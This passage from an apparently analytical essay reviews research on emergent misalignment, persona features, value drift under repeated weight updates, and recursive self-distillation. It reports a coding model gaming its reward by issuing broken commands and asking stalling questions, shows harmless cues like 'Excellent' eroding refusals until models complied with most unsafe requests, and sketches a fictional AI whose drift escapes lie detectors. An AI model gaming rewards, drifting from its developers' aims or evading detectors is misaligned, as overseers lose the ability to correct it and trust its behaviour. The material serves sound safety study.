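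The study has serious limits. One independent researcher conducted it on one model of modest size. The removal also destroyed the narrow skill, reducing a measure of how well the model had learned the bad advice from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf concedes that the operation may have removed the model's capacity to portray any character, which would prevent misalignment for a less interesting reason. The random directions matched the persona subspace in number, but they may carry less of the network's activity. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on Betley's code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one. The original control failed to replicate at this scale, though the effect of intent appeared in the first step of training.

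### Villains in the training text

Nadaf's model had already been trained as an assistant, so the persona subspace could have come from that stage or from the original training on human text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have better evidence on timing, from OLMo-3 7B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its original training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from 17 of these copies. The vectors were present after 0.22% of that training, about as early as the model could write text coherent enough to test. Vectors from these early copies still steered the finished assistant, though their direction kept changing as training went on. Assistant training later weakened some traits, mostly at the stage where the model learns from preferences between answers, but left the directions in place.

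To find the text that teaches a model these characters, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the relevant features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. The strongest matches were mostly blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. Villains, domination and coercive control came up repeatedly, and the features related to sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any topic. The models' real training data is secret, so the million documents are a substitute for it, and a document that activates a feature may not have created it.

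In the same study, strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The feature responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored".

Fine-tuning on the villainous documents themselves produced little misalignment. The rate never passed 4.6%, and at that rate a third of the answers were incoherent. When another model turned the documents into questions and answers, fine-tuning on these produced a rate of up to 10.4%, with most answers still coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from the original training to the role of assistant, so that the model needs examples of the assistant behaving like that character, and more stories about villains have little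 effect.

They add that, as far as they know, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report doing so in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using chemistry answers from the website Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. The two results may be compatible, because the Stack Overflow texts were already answers to questions, and the form of the text could matter more than who wrote it.

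### How an update changes the odds

The mixture picture used for prompts can also describe such an update. A corrupting text raises the odds of an ill-behaved character only while the text is in context. The evidence above suggests that narrow training mostly raises $\alpha$, the character's weight before the model reads anything.

In an invented example, a model's initial probability $\alpha$ of taking on a bad character is one in a million, and each sentence of a corrupting text multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. About three sentences bring the odds to even. If a bad update raises $\alpha$ to one in ten, one sentence is more than enough, and a fresh instance that has read nothing takes on the character a tenth of the time. Both the text and the update make an existing character more likely rather than creating a new one. A higher $\alpha$ would fit the original experiment, where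 the fine-tuned model was usually normal and occasionally monstrous.

If this is right, then for familiar human aims, changing a model's weights differs less from changing its notes than it seems to. A model with frozen weights can still play the tyrant, but by default it is unlikely to. Training on the population's own records might make the tyrant likely, but it wouldn't have to create him. The advantage of frozen weights would then be that they keep the starting odds low. A bad update changes those odds for every instance that runs on the new weights, whatever is in its files.

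Adding a vector to a model's activations shows that the weights can produce a character, but not that a written note can bring it out, because no instance can write an activation into a text file. In Liu and colleagues' tests, bad examples in the context affected some models but not several of the strongest. Training might bring out a character in those stronger models that no realistic note would.

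The tests also detect only familiar human evils, because the judge models mark down answers that endorse crime, cruelty or domination. An update could give a model an aim with no human precedent, and the model might still score well, so these experiments can't rule out that training creates new aims as well as strengthening old ones. They also involve one short course of training, and repeated updates could have different effects.

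### Damage to the characters themselves

There is some evidence that bad training can degrade a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep to one of them, as well as select among its existing characters. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue for this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and call the degradation persona-model collapse.

The study compared three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original, a copy fine-tuned on secure code and a copy fine-tuned on Betley's insecure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. For all four models, the version fine-tuned on insecure code gave more extreme answers and was less consistent when asked the same question again in the same role. The table shows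 the results for GPT-4o, with a personality questionnaire added as a check.

| Measure | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral questions answered at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality questions answered at either end of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Cases, out of 3,000, where repeated moral answers differed by 4 points or more | 0 | 2 | 109 |

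The insecure models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test. The insecure version of GPT-4o also made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same answer format, so it hadn't just lost the ability to follow instructions.

A switch to an evil character doesn't easily explain the insecure models' answers. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play a toxic character, their scores for care and fairness dropped. The insecure models, which weren't told to play a character, mostly gave high scores on every moral dimension, as if they had stopped distinguishing between them.

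The researchers then looked at the activations of Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many independent directions the differences between characters occupy, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the characters differ equally along two directions, each with a variance of 1, the ratio is $2^2/2 = 2$. If they differ along only one, it is 1. Moving every character the same distance toward evil leaves the ratio unchanged, so a fall means that the characters have become less varied. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original, and about seven percentage points of that drop did not occur in the secure model.

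This part of the evidence is fairly thin. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure model's ratio was only half a percentage point lower than the secure one's, and each condition had one training run. Much of the instability also came from fine-tuning in general. The researchers' measure of how repeatable the answers were fell by an average of 75% in the insecure models, but it also fell by 60% in the secure ones. With other harmful data and gentler training settings, the spread between characters rose by only 4% to 16%.

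Still, collapse would make weight updates different in kind from notes. A note leaves the model's full range of behaviours intact for the next reader, but bad training might shrink that range, probably removing some behaviours, including good ones. Such training could also weaken the influence of text on the model. The procurement office relies on its instances to read the rulebook and consistently act as the careful officials it describes. If training had blurred the difference between a careful official and a careless one, a perfectly preserved rulebook might no longer produce steady conduct. This is speculation from questionnaires, but it describes a way for weight changes to undermine the memory channel, and notes could not undermine the weights in the same way.

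Reweighting and collapse can happen together, and Costa and Vicente do not claim to have ruled this out. They propose separating the two by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its original answers in character, then checking whether the assistant turns bad anyway.

### Weak, uneven and absent effects

Narrow training often doesn't have the large effect that all of this assumes. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

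Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs. Three more showed the effect in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67, and the two affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few training steps and found that it had usually learned most of the narrow task before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and misalignment set in after that. In five of the seven runs where misalignment occurred, stopping training before that point avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and is avoidable.

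Their small models hardly reacted, but all four of Vetter's models, which had 27 billion weights or fewer, gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on harmful advice. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. Insecure code seems to cause little misalignment in small models, while bad medical or legal advice causes more. The tests and training settings also differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

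Newer models may be less susceptible. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, susceptibility ranged across almost the whole scale. The two most recent models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, and Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset. Among the other six, newer models weren't consistently less affected. Some of the apparent misalignment may be lost ability, since every model became less coherent and two lost more than five percentage points of capability.

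The effect is also uneven within a single model, where Zhang and colleagues found that some questions brought out far worse answers than others. The activations each question produced before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the model answered afterwards. This fits the idea that an update acts on what is already in the model, though at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

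Minor features of the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the model back and forth between misaligned and aligned through repeated rounds of training. Quick repair is therefore less reassuring than the OpenAI result made it seem, because the model may become misaligned again just as easily.

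A ruling population's model would presumably be very large, which on Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence makes it more vulnerable, but also much newer than any model tested, which may make it less so. The population could use early stopping, but that works only if somebody tests each saved copy for changes in character, using questions unrelated to the task, and is willing to give up the last few points of skill when the answers begin to show such changes.

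## How fast aims would drift if weights kept changing

Each fine-tuning experiment so far compares a model before and after one course of training, which gives the size of a shift but not a rate. If a population kept training its model, the speed of drift would also depend on how often it trained, how much of the training data was harmful or skewed, and whether successive shifts pointed the same way. Ten shifts of one unit each add up to ten units if they all point the same way, about three if their directions are random, and zero if each undoes the one before.

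In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, early stopping usually avoided emergent misalignment within a single run. But if every run left a small shift, those shifts could still add up over a thousand runs, so keeping each one small isn't enough.

### A simple model of drift

Let $d(t)$ be how far a model has moved on one trait after $t$ updates. For the procurement office, the trait could be how readily its instances disregard outside objections. The starting value is zero, and one unit is a change large enough for the people who deal with the office to notice. Then suppose that

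$$d(t+1) = (1-k)\,d(t) + m + s\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $m$ is a steady push in one direction. For each update, $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random number with mean zero and variance one, so $s$ sets the size of the random variation. Each update also removes a fraction $k$ of the accumulated drift, which pulls the character back toward where it started.

With $k = 0$, nothing pulls the model back. After $T$ updates, the average drift is $mT$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{T}$. Suppose, for illustration, that $m = 0.01$, $s = 0.05$ and the model is updated once a day. After 365 updates, the average drift is 3.65 units and the standard deviation is about 0.96, so the model would almost certainly end up caring noticeably less about objections.

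If $k = 0.05$, drift grows only until the pull back, $kd$, equals the push, at $d = m/k = 0.2$. The spread settles at $s/\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}$, or about 0.16. Both numbers would be the same after a century of daily updates as after one year. In this model, whether there is a pull back matters more than the exact size of the push.

The push is hard to see at first because each day's random change is typically five times as large. The accumulated push becomes as large as the accumulated noise only after $(s/m)^2 = 25$ updates.

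The spread describes the possible histories of one set of weights. If every instance runs on the same updated weights, they all get the same random changes and drift together. If a population instead trained a hundred separate branches of the model, with independent noise in each, the spread of the population's average would fall from 0.96 to about 0.1, but the average would still be 3.65, because the push is the same in every branch.

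### How often the weights change

Most companies that serve language models update them centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The software company Cursor said in March 2026 that it turns users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into training signals and produces a new version every five hours. That is about 1,750 versions a year.

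The table applies the invented values above to these schedules. Each cell gives the average drift after a year, with the spread in brackets.

| Updates in a year | No pull back ($k = 0$) | Pull back of 5% per update ($k = 0.05$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (monthly) | 0.12 (0.17) | 0.09 (0.13) |
| 365 (daily) | 3.65 (0.96) | 0.20 (0.16) |
| 1,752 (every five hours) | 17.5 (2.1) | 0.20 (0.16) |

This exaggerates the effect of frequency because it assumes that an update based on five hours of work pushes as hard as one based on a month. If the push is proportional to the amount of training, splitting a year's data into more updates leaves the yearly total at 3.65.

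A little evidence suggests that drift depends mainly on the amount of training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion weights that learned twenty tasks in sequence. The procedure recalculated the scale factors for the model's blocks of weights nine times. The average scale grew by 4.3% the first time and 2.4% the ninth, for a total of about 33%, with no sign of levelling off. The growth slowed because the model was writing less into its weights, and across nine runs the drift was almost exactly proportional to the amount written. The twenty-task sequence was run only once, and the scale of the weights doesn't measure the model's character. But if character behaves similarly, a population could slow its drift by learning less, though it would also do its work less well.

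### What would push in one direction

The most obvious source of steady drift is a reward that differs slightly from what anyone wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares an AI's on-the-job training to human work, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The incentive is the same every day, so its effects should mostly point the same way.

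In one small real example, Cursor's model Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards and to put off editing code by asking unnecessary questions, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. The developers noticed and could respond. A procurement office that rewarded quick signatures would apply the same kind of pressure, but nobody outside the office could change the reward.

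A push can also come from harmless data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested which harmless examples damage safety most. For each example, they measured the size of its gradient, the change to the weights that would best reduce the model's error on that example. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of the attacks in a standard test succeeded. Afterwards, 18.4% succeeded when the model had been trained on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% when the examples were picked at random, and 5.8% when they had gradients close to the median size.

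Many of the examples with large gradients called for a very short answer where the model would normally have written a long one. One-word office records such as "approved" might be examples of this kind.

Training on the large-gradient examples also moved the models' answers toward those of the pretrained model, the version before any assistant training. Bach and colleagues explain this with a theory called elasticity, in which a model tends to return to the behavior it learned from its original training text because there is so much more of that text than of safety training. They tested the idea directly by checking whether these gradients point back toward the pretrained weights, and found only modest correlations, and only in the last layer.

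If the theory is right, the model above needs a second spring that pulls toward the pretrained character. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this character is 10 units away and that the second spring closes 1% of the remaining gap at each update. With $k = 0.05$ and the same push as before, the drift would settle at about 1.8 units instead of 0.2.

Bach and colleagues also trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. Averaged over the stages, 36.7% of attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded after ordinary training and 10.2% after training on the examples with middling gradients. The rate was 31.1% after training on the same share of examples chosen at random, so training on less data explains little of the reduction. The results varied a lot between stages. The tests measured refusal of harmful requests and some general abilities, but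 not the models' aims.

The share of bad data also matters, but perhaps not in proportion. OpenAI's tests detected emergent misalignment only once the share of bad examples passed a threshold, although the toxic persona feature already responded at 5%. Nobody knows whether training on 5% bad data every day for a year would eventually cause visible misalignment. Bach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that safety fails abruptly when the weights leave a certain region. If so, steady updates in one direction might cause little visible change until the weights reached the edge of that region.

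### When shifts point different ways

Ordinary training can improve some traits while worsening others. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour. Several of these reflect a model's aims more directly than refusal does, such as whether it accepts correction, seeks power or prefers to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning on worked answers moved a typical score by 4.96 percentage points. Of the 60 combinations of model and aspect, 28 improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same. The largest changes were in safety and in the group of tests that includes power-seeking.

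The balance is across different traits, so it doesn't show that any one trait varies randomly over many updates, which is what the model of drift follows. A trait that got worse in one run could get worse in every run. In one of the small models, the ability to follow instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first check during training and by 11.8 points at the end, but sycophancy got worse early and then partly recovered. Even where behaviour recovered, the models' internal activations kept moving away from the original. Elcock and colleagues think early stopping is unlikely to prevent this kind of drift, because much of it appears by the time the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they studied insecure code.

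Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers moved a typical behaviour score by only 1.53 points. This might give a ruling population only limited comfort, because a computer can check a mathematics answer but can't easily check whether a contract served the public. The office's rewards would therefore probably be more like Cursor's than like Elcock's.

### What could pull a model back

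One candidate for $k$ is a training penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original. Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty, and in two of their models, raising its strength from zero to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty held back good changes as well as bad ones, so it would slow improvement in a population that started out cruel.

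Bach and colleagues found that a similar penalty helped much less. On Qwen2.5, attack success was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it, and Qwen3 did very slightly worse with it. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since the weakest one Elcock and colleagues tried also did little.

The penalty's effect depends on which version of the model it uses as a reference. It pulls the model back if the reference is always the model as released, but if the reference is yesterday's version, it limits only the size of each step and not the total drift. Halving both $m$ and $s$ in the example, with $k$ still zero, gives an average drift of 1.8 units after a year, and the drift keeps growing. Some common methods have this weakness. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a standard reinforcement learning method that limits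 how far each update moves the model from its previous policy.

The survey also describes rehearsal, which stores examples from earlier training and mixes them into later training. Regular character training would be a form of rehearsal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers might require a small amount of it every day before a model goes back into use. Developers currently have a last-mover advantage because safety training and testing come last. Learning on the job removes that advantage, and daily character training would partly restore it. The post cautions that a method that lets a model keep learning skills might not work as well for keeping its character.

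The amount of character training would have to grow in proportion to the amount of training the office did on its own records. In the model of drift, the settled level is $m/k$, so if the office did ten times as much training on its records and the same amount of character training, its drift would settle ten times as far out. The character training examples would also have to stay the same. If the population rewrote them each year to match its current views, they would pull it toward wherever it had already drifted.

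Experiments on realignment suggest how strongly further training could pull on a model's aims. *An Emergent Mirage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on financial advice in three phases, either bad, good and bad again, or good, bad and good again. In the initial experiments, about 40 examples of good advice realigned a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through another phase of bad advice. That resistance disappeared, along with most of the rapid realignment, once the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers.

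The corrected result still supports a pull back, because good data did move the model back toward good behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea that correction makes the model immune to later pushes. Each correction would undo past drift and leave the next push as strong as before, as the equation assumes. Three phases are too few to show whether small traces build up over hundreds of cycles.

The pull back could also weaken with time. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes a fictional AI, Agent-0, whose growing memories keep moving it away from its developers' intentions. The developers adjust its training until their lie detectors stop firing, but each correction works a little less well than the one before. Because they correct only the drift that the detectors pick up, the surviving versions are increasingly those whose drift goes undetected. In the example, if $k$ fell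 from 0.05 to 0.01, the settled drift would rise from 0.2 to 1 unit and the spread from 0.16 to 0.35. No experiment shows this happening, but the story gives a reason to doubt that $k$ would stay constant for a century, particularly when the population runs its own detectors.

### Where in the model the updates go

Drift might also depend on which weights an update changes. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared three places to store new knowledge in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose main network has 125 billion weights. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, starting with Northern Sami and ending with Amharic, with 5,000 examples for each.

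One version changed only the rows of a very large lookup table near the start of the network. The last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads. Wu calls the table a memory, but it is part of the weights, because training sets its values. Another version trained a fresh LoRA adapter for each language and merged it into the main weights. The remaining version kept training one shared adapter throughout.

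Wu then gave each version general mathematics and programming problems and recorded its activations just before it chose a word. With the activations for all the problems stacked in a matrix $K$, the measure of change is

$$r = \frac{\lVert K_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert K_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

A value of 26% means that the change is about a quarter of the size of the original activations.

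| Where updates went | Change on maths inputs | Change on code inputs | Accuracy on the seven languages | Maths problems solved, out of 128 (71 before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table only | 26% | 15% | 56.9% | 68 |
| A new adapter per language, merged | 64% | 35% | 69.0% | 94 |
| One shared adapter | 97% | 39% | 65.8% | 32 |

On the mathematics inputs, the version with the lookup table had changed by 25% after one language and stayed between 21% and 26% for the rest of the sequence. The shared adapter went from 46% to 97%, and the merged adapters rose to 76% and then fell to 64%.

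To see why the totals differ, let $v_j$ be the change in activations from update $j$. The squared size of the total change is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{a<b} \langle v_a, v_b \rangle$$

The last sum is positive when updates point the same way, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they partly undo one another. Seven updates of equal size produce a total change 7 times the size of one update if they are aligned, and about 2.6 times if they are unrelated. In the model of drift, aligned updates correspond to the steady push, unrelated updates to the random variation, and updates that partly undo one another to the pull back.

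Wu divided the square of the total change by the sum of the squared steps, which gives 1 for unrelated updates. On mathematics inputs the ratio was 0.56 for the shared adapter, 0.41 for the merged adapters and 0.15 for the table. Later updates partly reversed earlier ones in all three methods, most of all in the table, though the table's individual steps weren't especially small.

Changes to the table don't affect how the model processes a text that uses none of the changed rows, and all seven languages together changed only 0.21% of the rows. However, the model learned less with the table than with the adapters. After training on Northern Sami, it inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly with the table and 31 or 32 with the adapters. Later languages also interfered with earlier ones, because they shared rows for formatting.

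Wu's follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (2026), keeps the original table fixed and writes changes to a separate patch, so clearing the patch restores the original model. The method stayed stable over 35,000 writes, but the average change on general inputs rose to 32.8%, from 20.75% in the earlier experiment. Most of the early-layer change on mathematics came from eight rows that every example used for formatting. In the procurement office, a standard phrase at the top of every contract could have the same effect. Anything the model learned in the rows for that phrase would affect all its contracts, although the population could find those rows and reset them.

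The comparison used one order of languages and one training run per method. A smaller test on Llama 3 8B, with an added lookup table, gave the same ranking for general inputs.

### Why a change in representations isn't a change in values

The measure records how far activations moved on mathematics and programming problems, not how that movement affected behaviour, so the 97% doesn't show that the shared adapter nearly replaced the model's character. The merged adapters changed the mathematics activations by 64%, and the model then solved more problems than before. The shared adapter changed them by 97%, and the model solved fewer than half as many. Much of both effects came from the format of the answers, since the scoring software often couldn't find a final answer to mark. The general measure also didn't predict how much a model would forget of the languages it had learned.

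A small overall change could also come with a large change in values. In Nadaf's experiments, a few directions out of 5,120 were enough to make a model broadly misaligned, and a shift along those few might barely change the total across all 5,120. Elcock and colleagues found that the movement of directions for particular concepts, such as power-seeking, closely tracked changes in behaviour, with correlations of up to 0.95. Measuring a few well-chosen directions is therefore more informative about character than measuring the total. Wu measured only the total, and neither the training nor the tests concerned aims.

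No published study appears to have measured value drift in a deployed model over months of weight updates. The experiments above trained a model on at most twenty tasks in a row, and nobody was using those models for real work. Shao and colleagues followed two self-training models for 200 steps and saw safety fall gradually, but that was one course of training measured by safety tests. Cursor has real users and updates its model frequently, but the improvements daily.dev reports are that users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, complained 3.13% less and waited 10.3% less for answers.

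Frequent updates also make such a study hard to carry out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety institutes test a fixed version of a model, and the result holds until the next update. At Cursor's pace, nine newer versions would come out during a two-day evaluation.

Short experiments can't fill the gap. With the invented values from the example, seven updates would produce an average push of 0.07 units and a random spread of 0.13. A study that short would probably miss the push, even though it would move the model more than three units in a year if nothing pulled the model back.

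## Writing accumulated context into the next model's weights

Besides training its next model on records of its work, a population could use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a text as it would with that text in context. The next model would then behave from the start as the present one does after reading its notes. If the procurement office did this every year, last year's notes would become part of this year's default behaviour.

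### How a model learns to act on a text it can't see

Suppose the office has a long file of advice about contracts and wants its instances to follow it without reading it. One round of context distillation goes as follows:

1. The office makes two copies of its current model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student whose weights can change.
2. It collects questions on which the file has some bearing. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, had a language model write 1,000 questions about each document.
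3. The teacher reads the file and a question, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
4. The student reads only the question and gives its own probabilities.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. After many questions, the office discards the file and puts the student to work.

For a file $c$ and a question $q$, the student's loss is

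$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid q, c)\;\|\;\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights and $\theta'$ for the student's. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the teacher, having read the file, assigns 70% probability to signing a contract at once and 30% to waiting, while the student assigns 20% and 80%. The loss is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.8)$, or about 0.58. If training brings the loss to zero, the student signs at once 70% of the time without having seen the file.

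An answer has many tokens, so the comparison needs a text to run along, and either model can write it. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the answer with the file in view, and the student learns to follow it. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer without the file, and training compares the two models' probabilities at each token the student chose. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, write the two losses for a request $x$, some extra text $f$ and an answer $y$:

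$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

In this version, called self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The bar marks probabilities that training treats as fixed numbers. If they weren't fixed, training could reduce the loss by making the model ignore $f$.

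Off-policy training makes the student practise answers it might never have written, whereas on-policy training corrects only the answers it already tends to write.

Distillation doesn't capture everything that a text does. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure the share that survives by comparing a model's score without the context ($P_0$), its score with the context ($P_c$) and the updated model's score without it ($P'$):

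$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{P' - P_0}{P_c - P_0}$$

After 50 factual edits were written one by one into a model with 14 billion weights, the rate was 88.9%, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on other material. The same calculation on Zheng's results for a model with 7 billion weights gives about 55% on each of two sets of reading questions. These figures concern facts, and a change of character might transfer more completely than facts do, or less.

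### How the shifts could add up

Suppose context can move a model's behaviour at most one unit from its default, and each round of distillation writes 0.3 of that shift into the weights. These numbers are invented, though 0.3 is lower than the measured rates for facts. If the weights stay frozen, every instance remains within one unit of the original default for as long as the population lasts. With distillation, the default can move to 0.3 after one round, and new context can then take an instance to 1.3. The new model becomes the teacher for the next round.

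| Rounds of distillation | Default if every shift points the same way | Furthest point context can then reach | Typical distance of the default if directions are random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30 | 31 | 3 |

The last column is $0.3\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds. This ratchet resembles genetic assimilation in biology, in which a trait that organisms first showed only under certain conditions becomes inherited.

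Ten rounds move the default by 3 only if the shifts are all in the same direction. That is plausible for a population whose instances share weights, files and incentives.

The population must also drop its old weights. If the office went back to the original model each January and distilled only the past year's notes, its default would never be more than 0.3 from where it began.

Finally, context must still be able to shift a model that has already moved, and whether it can depends on what the notes contain. A note telling instances to be quicker than last year could have the same effect every time, but a note describing a particular kind of official loses its effect once the model has become that kind of official. If the notes always describe a character one unit from the original default, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap, the default reaches 0.97 after ten rounds and never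 passes 1.

Zheng and colleagues derive a related limit for perfect distillation. Let $\theta_1$ be a model that behaves without notes exactly as the original behaves after reading the first year's notes $c_1$. Distil $\theta_1$ with the second year's notes $c_2$ to get $\theta_2$, which behaves as $\theta_1$ does after reading $c_2$, and so as the original does after reading both years. Continuing in this way gives

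$$\pi_{\theta_n}(y \mid q) = \pi_{\theta}(y \mid q, [c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n])$$

So a chain of perfect distillations never produces behaviour that the original model couldn't have shown given all the notes. If the notes fit into its context, the population stays inside its original reachable set. Distillation still changes the model's default behaviour, and a new instance can no longer start work without the influence of the old notes. If a century of notes is too long for any context, the chain can lead to behaviour that no permitted text could have produced in the original model.

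Real distillation is far from perfect. Zheng and colleagues tested methods that write each new document into the same LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier. With one method, a model with half a billion weights answered questions about a document fairly well just after learning it. After learning one more document, it gave the exact answer to only 5.6% of the questions in one test set.

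Such forgetting would weaken the ratchet, because shifts that later training overwrites can't add up. This kind of training cut a 7-billion-weight model's score on a test of common sense from 85% to about 20%, which is what guessing would give. The Cortex method avoids much of this forgetting by freezing what it wrote earlier, adding new weights for each update and training again on old questions. A population that solved forgetting this way would also make the ratchet more reliable.

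### Praise that wore away refusals

The closest experiment to a ratchet is Abdel Sadek's study of recursive self-distillation, in which each updated model becomes the teacher for the next step. The team used two open models with 14 billion weights each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They took 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely, and added a short cue that only the teacher could see. The cues included "Excellent" and "I like Owls", with "Do not help with my request" as a control.

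At each step the model answered one request, and training moved its behaviour without the cue toward its behaviour with the cue. The next step started from the changed weights. The team then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests, using a judge model to decide whether each reply complied.

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 after only four passes through the 20 requests (80 small updates), and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 after six passes (120 updates). The remark about owls had a similarly strong effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. On-policy training had a smaller effect, with "Excellent" raising compliance to between 47% and 57%. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

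The team reported each model at the point where its misalignment peaked on a separate set of test questions, after excluding versions that had started to produce nonsense. The figures therefore show the models at their worst, and a model stopped at a random moment would probably look less misaligned. If training goes on long enough, the output degenerates, for instance into repetitions of the cue.

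Neither harmless cue made the original models less safe when it was in the context; they refused at least as often as before. A person checking the notes would have found nothing wrong with "Excellent", and would have seen refusals in the first round of answers.

Two further tests showed that the recursion was essential. Compliance didn't rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they trained the models directly on the 20 safe answers that the original teacher had written. This supports the idea that a population must drop its old weights for the ratchet to work.

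The result also shows how far real training can depart from Zheng's perfect chain. A perfect chain of a hundred distillations with "Excellent" would produce a model that acts as the original does after reading the word a hundred times. The team didn't test that prompt, but it seems unlikely to make a model comply with 97% of unsafe requests. The compliance more likely came from small copying errors that each new teacher passed on and enlarged.

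The researchers suggest that safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply, where a model begins either to refuse or to help. In their account, any cue slightly changes the probabilities of those words, and the recursion amplifies the change. In Qwen3, the difference between the original and the updated model grew during training and was concentrated in the first few tokens. The control cue would then be safe because it makes the words that begin a refusal more likely. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't yet predict which other cues would be dangerous.

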